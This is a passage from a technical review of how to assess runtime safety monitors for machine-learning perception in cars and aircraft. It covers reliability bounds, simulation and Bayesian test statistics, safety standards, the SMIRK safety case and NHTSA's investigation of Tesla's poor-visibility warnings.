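Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

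Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. Hence

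P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

No covariance appears. For a working channel with a separate monitor, the corresponding bound is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + f_A × p_B

where *f*_A is the failure rate of the working channel, *p*_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. With one network failure in 10,000 hours and a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the product is one in a million hours. But if a dirty lens defeats both once in 100,000 hours, *M* alone is ten times that.

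A learned monitor gains nothing from this bound, because it is known to miss some errors. That makes *p*_B equal to 1, and the bound is then no better than the network's own failure rate. Under Littlewood and Rushby's approach, a single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and developers have to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a monitor that misses one error in a hundred is hardly quasi-perfect either. Monitors that read the network's activations or the same camera image also share with the network most of what *M* is supposed to keep small.

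Simple rules could meet the condition more easily, but a perfect program can still check the wrong thing. In 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. It had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one demand to another. Testers therefore have to measure how reliably the two match, and no proof about the program can replace that measurement. The same applies to the runway detector's position monitor.

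### A better driver with a less useful monitor

Coverage can also fall when developers improve the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained one neural network to drive a car directly from sensor data and saved five versions as training progressed. The monitor tracked obstacles by lidar, without machine learning, and braked if the car came too close to an obstacle for its speed.

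Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four traffic levels and four random seeds. Terrosi and colleagues recorded every drive without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and removed the hazard they wanted to test.

Training reduced the crashes of the network alone, though not steadily. Here are the second and fifth versions, the two safest without a monitor:

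| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the monitored car became less safe even though the network itself became safer. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. An assessor who combined the old coverage with the new crash rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

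The 4% rise in default traffic could be due to chance, since there were only 600 drives per traffic level and each could end in at most one crash. The monitored car was also safer with the fifth version than with the first, so training helped overall. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was unrealistically dangerous, that they did not let the monitor cause accidents, and that the experiment shows only that the effect can happen. They monitored a complete driving network, not a perception network, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that. Suppose a perception network makes 100 hazardous errors and its monitor catches 90. If retraining removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10, coverage falls from 90% to 50%, and the monitored car is no safer than before. It becomes less safe only if the retrained network makes new errors that the monitor misses.

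### When the evidence lapses

Retraining is therefore a reason to test the network and monitor together again, and Terrosi and colleagues recommend doing so after every change. This is a heavy burden for a manufacturer that updates its software every month. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would drive 2.5 million hours with each version. Even with no failures, that would only support a claim of at most one failure in about 830,000 hours.

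A new camera changes the inputs of both components, including the normal ranges that developers used to set the monitor's thresholds. A new region can matter even with the same software and only familiar types of scene, because some types become more common and others less. In the invented example above, suppose 5% of encounters in a new city are difficult instead of 1%. The network then fails three times as often, the monitor misses 50% of those failures instead of 30%, and double failures become five times as frequent.

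Throwing away all earlier evidence after each change would be wasteful, though. A car that has driven safely through a winter in one city probably won't become dangerous there in summer. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give the old evidence.

### Sampling rare events in simulation

Simulation can produce hazardous errors much faster than road driving can. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If the 20 million road miles had included no fatal accidents, the rule of three would support a claim of less than one fatal accident per 7 million miles, approximately.

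Testers can gain more by simulating difficult encounters on purpose and correcting for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of encounter *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

In the example with two kinds of encounter, a million simulations in natural proportions would produce about six double failures, too few for a precise estimate. If half the simulated encounters were difficult, there would be about 300. Each would count as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, which again gives 6 per million, but the typical random error would fall from about 40% to 6%.

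Like the weighting of calibration images in conformal prediction, this correction depends on accurate assumed proportions, and it cannot account for scenes that are missing altogether. If testers assume that difficult encounters make up 1% of real traffic and the true figure is 3%, their estimate will be three times too low, however many simulations they run. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed information. Validation is particularly important for monitors because real and synthetic rain can give very different results.

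### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the quality of the design or the record of a similar system. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 80% sure that the failure probability is at most ε", and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

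Suppose the assessor is sure to degree θ that the probability of failure per scenario is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most *p*. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly ε if the assessor is right and barely above *p* if not. After *n* scenarios without a failure, the confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If an assessor is already 80% sure (θ = 0.8) that the system fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios (ε), reaching 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 (*p*) takes about 1,730 scenarios, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. For a target of one failure in ten million hours, the same proportions reduce the testing needed from 30 million hours to about 17 million. That is still far beyond a test fleet, and it requires the assessor to be 80% sure beforehand that the system fails no more than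 once in 100 million hours. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that the method can deliver enough confidence for moderate targets, but that extreme ones need evidence that justifies very strong prior beliefs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to an unchanged vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They keep the three values above and also assume the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, since adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and more winter scenarios add very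 little.

These percentages seem too high. The formula above gives 82.7% for 200 scenarios without any winter evidence, and its worst-case distribution is compatible with all the conditions in the paper, so a conservative method should not give 84.4%. The general conclusion that old evidence retains some value, but much less per scenario than new evidence, is more plausible than the exact exchange rate.

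Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. For a monitored network, an assessor would need grounds to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed that better test scores for the network alone would not be enough.

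## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Every calculation of how much to test starts from a target, such as at most one hazardous failure in a million hours. Engineers have to decide which failures are hazardous before they can set that target. Safety standards describe how to make that decision but mostly leave the target to the developer.

### Turning a safety aim into a requirement

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a machine could hurt someone. Ferreira and colleagues describe how Machin and colleagues used one to design monitors. The analysts first write each safety aim in ordinary language, for example that a robot must not collide with a human, and then turn it into a condition on quantities the monitor can measure. For the factory robot described earlier, the condition compares the robot's braking distance with the distance its laser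 measures.

Analysts cannot define such a condition for camera pixels, so they have to work out which of the network's errors are dangerous, and in which situations.

Rules about the image are possible where the scene is very regular. Cappi and colleagues, cited by Dario and colleagues, translated the operating limits of a landing system into limits on the image. If a runway is 45 metres wide and the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, the runway is 45 × 2,000 / 5,556 ≈ 16 pixels wide in the image at the far end of the landing cone, 5,556 metres away, and about 608 pixels wide at the near end, 148 metres away. A monitor that is given the aircraft's distance can therefore reject a box whose width is clearly wrong. On a street, such rules catch only gross errors.

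### Which errors matter, and when

Classification failure mode and effects analysis (CFMEA), which Ferreira and colleagues credit to Salay and colleagues, adapts a long-established engineering method. In the original method, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. In CFMEA, the failures are classification errors. The table applies the idea to the emergency brake that Ferreira and colleagues use as an example, which should stop the car for a pedestrian and slow it slightly for a moving vehicle:

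| Really ahead | Network reports | Car's reaction | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | nothing | keeps its speed | hits the pedestrian |
| Pedestrian | moving vehicle | slows slightly | hits the pedestrian at a lower speed |
| Moving vehicle | nothing | keeps its speed | runs into the vehicle |
| Moving vehicle | pedestrian | stops | a car behind runs into it |
| Nothing | pedestrian | stops | a car behind runs into it |
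| Nothing | moving vehicle | slows slightly | loses a little time |

A monitor could ignore the last error, but an ordinary detection rate counts it as much as the first. The ranking also depends on how the car reacts. If the car stopped for vehicles as well as pedestrians, confusing the two would no longer matter.

Missing a pedestrian is dangerous only in some situations. Dreossi and colleagues search for states of the whole system in which a network error breaks a stated property, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian". Engineers can find these states by comparing a car whose network is always right with the same car when its network fails, and looking for states where only the first is safe.

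For example, suppose a pedestrian steps into the road *d* metres ahead of a car travelling at speed *v*. The network reports the pedestrian half a second late, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². It would have stopped in time with a perfect network if *d* was greater than *v*²/12, so the delay causes a collision only if

v²/12 < d ≤ v²/12 + 0.5v

| Speed | Collision even with a perfect network | Collision because of the delay | No collision despite the delay |
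|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | up to 8.3 m | 8.3 to 13.3 m | over 13.3 m |
| 20 m/s | up to 33.3 m | 33.3 to 43.3 m | over 43.3 m |
| 30 m/s | up to 75 m | 75 to 90 m | over 90 m |

Engineers can derive a requirement for the monitor from the middle column. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a pedestrian 40 metres away has 6.7 metres left before it must brake, which it covers in a third of a second. The monitor has to detect the miss and the brakes have to respond within that time. A longer error widens the range of dangerous distances. At that speed, a pedestrian missed for two seconds is in danger anywhere from 33 to 73 metres away.

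Real traffic has too many variables for a formula like this, so engineers would have to run the search in simulation. Ferreira and colleagues consider both methods a promising way to focus monitors on the dangerous errors, but found that nobody had yet used them this way.

Interviews with practitioners suggest that specifying a monitor is hard in industry too. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Safety Critical ML Applications* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop learned models for cars and telecommunications, and identified 17 challenges in six groups. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these challenges are.

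### Binding rules, voluntary standards and guidance

The main texts differ in legal force and in how much they leave to the developer:

| Text | Status | What it asks about monitoring | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it | Self-checks, and detection of conditions that shorten the sensing range | Sensing range and takeover time |
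| ISO 21448, on hazards without a malfunction | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | An acceptable response to conditions that trigger hazards | The developer sets the criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 | Safety measures in operation as well as in development | The developer sets the criteria |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 | A safety case, with indicators tracked in service | No fixed pass mark |
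| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Guidance, followed by a rule proposal in November 2025 | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and the model's internal picture of the situation | Targets for the aircraft, not for the monitor |

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a manufacturer must show how the system detects conditions that reduce its sensing range and how it compensates, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The original version, which covers speeds up to 60 km/h, requires the system to sense at least 46 metres ahead. After asking the driver to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car itself. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in that time, relying on perception that may already be poor. The regulation does not specify what share of a perception network's errors a monitor must catch.

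A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, drafted between 2024 and 2026, relies more on a safety case and audits of how the manufacturer manages safety. The United States does not apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate suspected defects once the vehicles are on the road.

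ISO 21448 is the most relevant of the voluntary standards because it covers hazards that can occur when a system is working as designed, such as a network missing a pedestrian in fog. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. As Borg and colleagues summarise the ISO 21448 process, developers look for conditions, such as fog, that could trigger a hazard, and judge whether the system would respond acceptably. If it would not, they change the system, for instance by adding a monitor. They then test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard leaves each developer to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

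Valentin and colleagues give aviation's target for a whole transport aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. If a network failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours and a monitor were the only other safeguard, the monitor could miss at most one in 100,000 of these failures for the aircraft to meet the target. The three runway monitors of Dario and colleagues together missed about half of the network's errors. The comparison is rough, since many of those errors were slightly inaccurate bounding boxes and a landing system would have other safeguards, but it indicates that such monitors are far from enough on their own to support a safety argument.

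EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Valentin and colleagues read it as naming three things to monitor: the model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. They say that finding technical means to provide evidence about the internal representation is still an open problem for neural networks. Dario and colleagues say that EASA stresses detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recommends collecting training data that match the operational design domain. EASA's 2025 rule proposal is a consultation document, so it creates no obligations unless the agency adopts it.

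### SMIRK's safety case

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake for pedestrians, is an example of how developers fill in what the standards leave open. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to testing it in the complete system, and requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

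The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned the "if" into a requirement to recognise pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. SMIRK uses its monitor to meet the second requirement.

They also set numerical targets for the pedestrian recognition component, which includes both the network and the monitor. Besides missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, it has to meet these targets within 80 metres:

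- It identifies pedestrians with 93% accuracy.
- It makes no more than 0.1% false detections per image.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
- In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it misses no pedestrian more than once.

The last target is useful because it limits runs of misses, which a per-image rate does not. It is also stricter if misses are independent, because a component that missed a pedestrian in 7% of images would meet the five-image condition only about 96% of the time. To reach 99%, it would have to miss a pedestrian in no more than about 3% of images.

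Borg and colleagues adapted most of the targets from earlier publications. The 93% target comes from an example in AMLAS, which they checked with a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. They did not calculate the targets from an acceptable rate of injuries, so the hazard analysis that begins the safety case does not determine them.

The monitor has no detection or false alarm target of its own. Borg and colleagues set its threshold so that it rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers. If the two numbers are equal, the monitor makes as many false alarms as misses, regardless of how much harm each causes. They had rated missed pedestrians as a more severe hazard than ghost braking, and the monitor's false alarms can cause missed pedestrians. They could have chosen the threshold to reflect that difference in severity.

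SMIRK's monitor ignores objects less than 10 metres away because its results for close-up images were highly unreliable. It also applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that it has rejected stays rejected in every later image. A false alarm in the first image of a pedestrian therefore means that SMIRK never brakes for that pedestrian, whereas without the policy it might delay braking by only a tenth of a second.

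The system tests included 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, for which SMIRK should not brake. Borg and colleagues chose these from 324 combinations of position, speed and shape so that every pair of settings occurred at least once, and ran each again with small random changes. These tests can reveal faults in the design, but passing all 26 runs would be weak evidence of a low failure rate. The shapes are also unlike many things on a real road that a network might mistake for a person, such as a statue or a poster. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

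The safety case is stronger on the independence of its testing. One company led the network's development, and the testing was led by engineers from another company who had taken no part in that development. They used pedestrian figures absent from the training data. The team also found that image scores can be a poor measure of the car's behaviour. A box that overlapped the true one too little counted as a false detection, even when braking for it would have been correct.

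The safety case for SMIRK was large even though the system's operational design domain was very limited. Borg and colleagues warn against using the system in a real vehicle.

### Monitoring in industry

Outside the safety literature, "monitoring" often means checking a product over days or weeks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic publications and 36 other sources, such as company blogs and white papers, on learned systems in general, from fraud detection to cars. In the systems it describes, software typically collects a model's inputs and predictions, calculates statistics and alerts engineers if these change. Correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so engineers use these changes as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

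Monitoring across a fleet can show that a camera network is getting worse, but it cannot make an individual car brake for a pedestrian. A vehicle needs both fleet-wide and on-board monitoring, since the manufacturer also has to learn whether its assumptions about traffic and weather still hold. Naveed and colleagues found that academic and industrial sources differed on the goals of monitoring and on what to monitor, that researchers often overlooked practitioners' problems, and that automated, customisable tools were scarce.

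### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

The most detailed public record of a perception monitor in service comes from an investigation of Tesla. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to recognise when the cameras' view was too poor and to warn the driver. This safety monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, relies on the driver to act on the warning.

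NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the suspected problem as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had narrowed the suspected problem to the monitor. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency says the system had failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is not a finding that a defect exists. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

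In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that investigators found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Both perception and the monitor failed in these crashes. Glare or dust in front of a shared camera could plausibly cause both failures.

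Tesla began to develop an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. These figures don't give a detection rate, because investigators selected the cases for ending in a crash, and nobody has published how often the monitor warned a driver in time. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

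On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them concern matters that a developer would need to settle for any perception monitor:

- How long does the system take to recognise an obscured view after the cause first comes into sight, and how long until it alerts the driver and disengages?
- Which kinds of reduced visibility can it not recognise?
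- How many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust?
- How many true and false positives and negatives did the monitor produce, and at what threshold?
- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare?
- When Tesla changed the software to reduce false braking in poor visibility, what happened to the number of missed detections?

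NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A correct alarm doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice it, and a detection rate doesn't measure whether drivers notice. Tesla must answer the letter by law, with an original deadline of 12 August 2026 and penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, but the letter sets no minimum performance for the monitor.

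The questions about timing matter because a driver needs a long warning. If a car travels at 25 m/s, the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s², it covers 62.5 metres before braking and 52 metres while braking. The alert therefore has to come about 115 metres before a stationary obstacle, or 4.6 seconds at the car's initial speed. If fog hides the obstacle until it is 60 metres away, a monitor that responds only to the obstacle will alert the driver too late for a full stop, so the monitor has to warn about the fog itself.

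On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into needless braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited the low hazard shown in the cases. This suggests that false braking in those cars did limited harm. It doesn't show how dangerous a monitor's false alarms are, because the investigation covered unexpected deceleration in general, and a stronger or more frequent reaction could cause more crashes.

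### Demands and published evidence

The table compares what published evaluations usually report about a monitor with what developers need to show about it, judging by the standards, SMIRK's safety case and NHTSA's questions.

| Demand | Evidence needed | What evaluations usually report |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-based targets | Limits on the errors that can cause harm, derived from a hazard analysis | One detection rate or AUROC for all errors, or for unfamiliar images |
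| Representative data | Tests across the operating conditions, with known shares of fog, glare and other difficult cases | Public datasets and artificial corruption, seldom in the proportions a vehicle meets |
| Closed-loop effect | Harm prevented and caused when the vehicle reacts to alarms | Scores on stored images, with a smaller number of simulations and few road tests |
| Timing | Time from the start of a dangerous condition to the alarm and the completed reaction | Computing time per image, and only occasionally the warning time before a crash |
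| Independence | How often the network and the monitor fail together, checked by people who built neither | Separate scores for the two, often with the same camera and the same developers |
| Upkeep | Records from service, and a new assessment after each change to the network, sensors or operating area | Results for one version of the network, without records from service |
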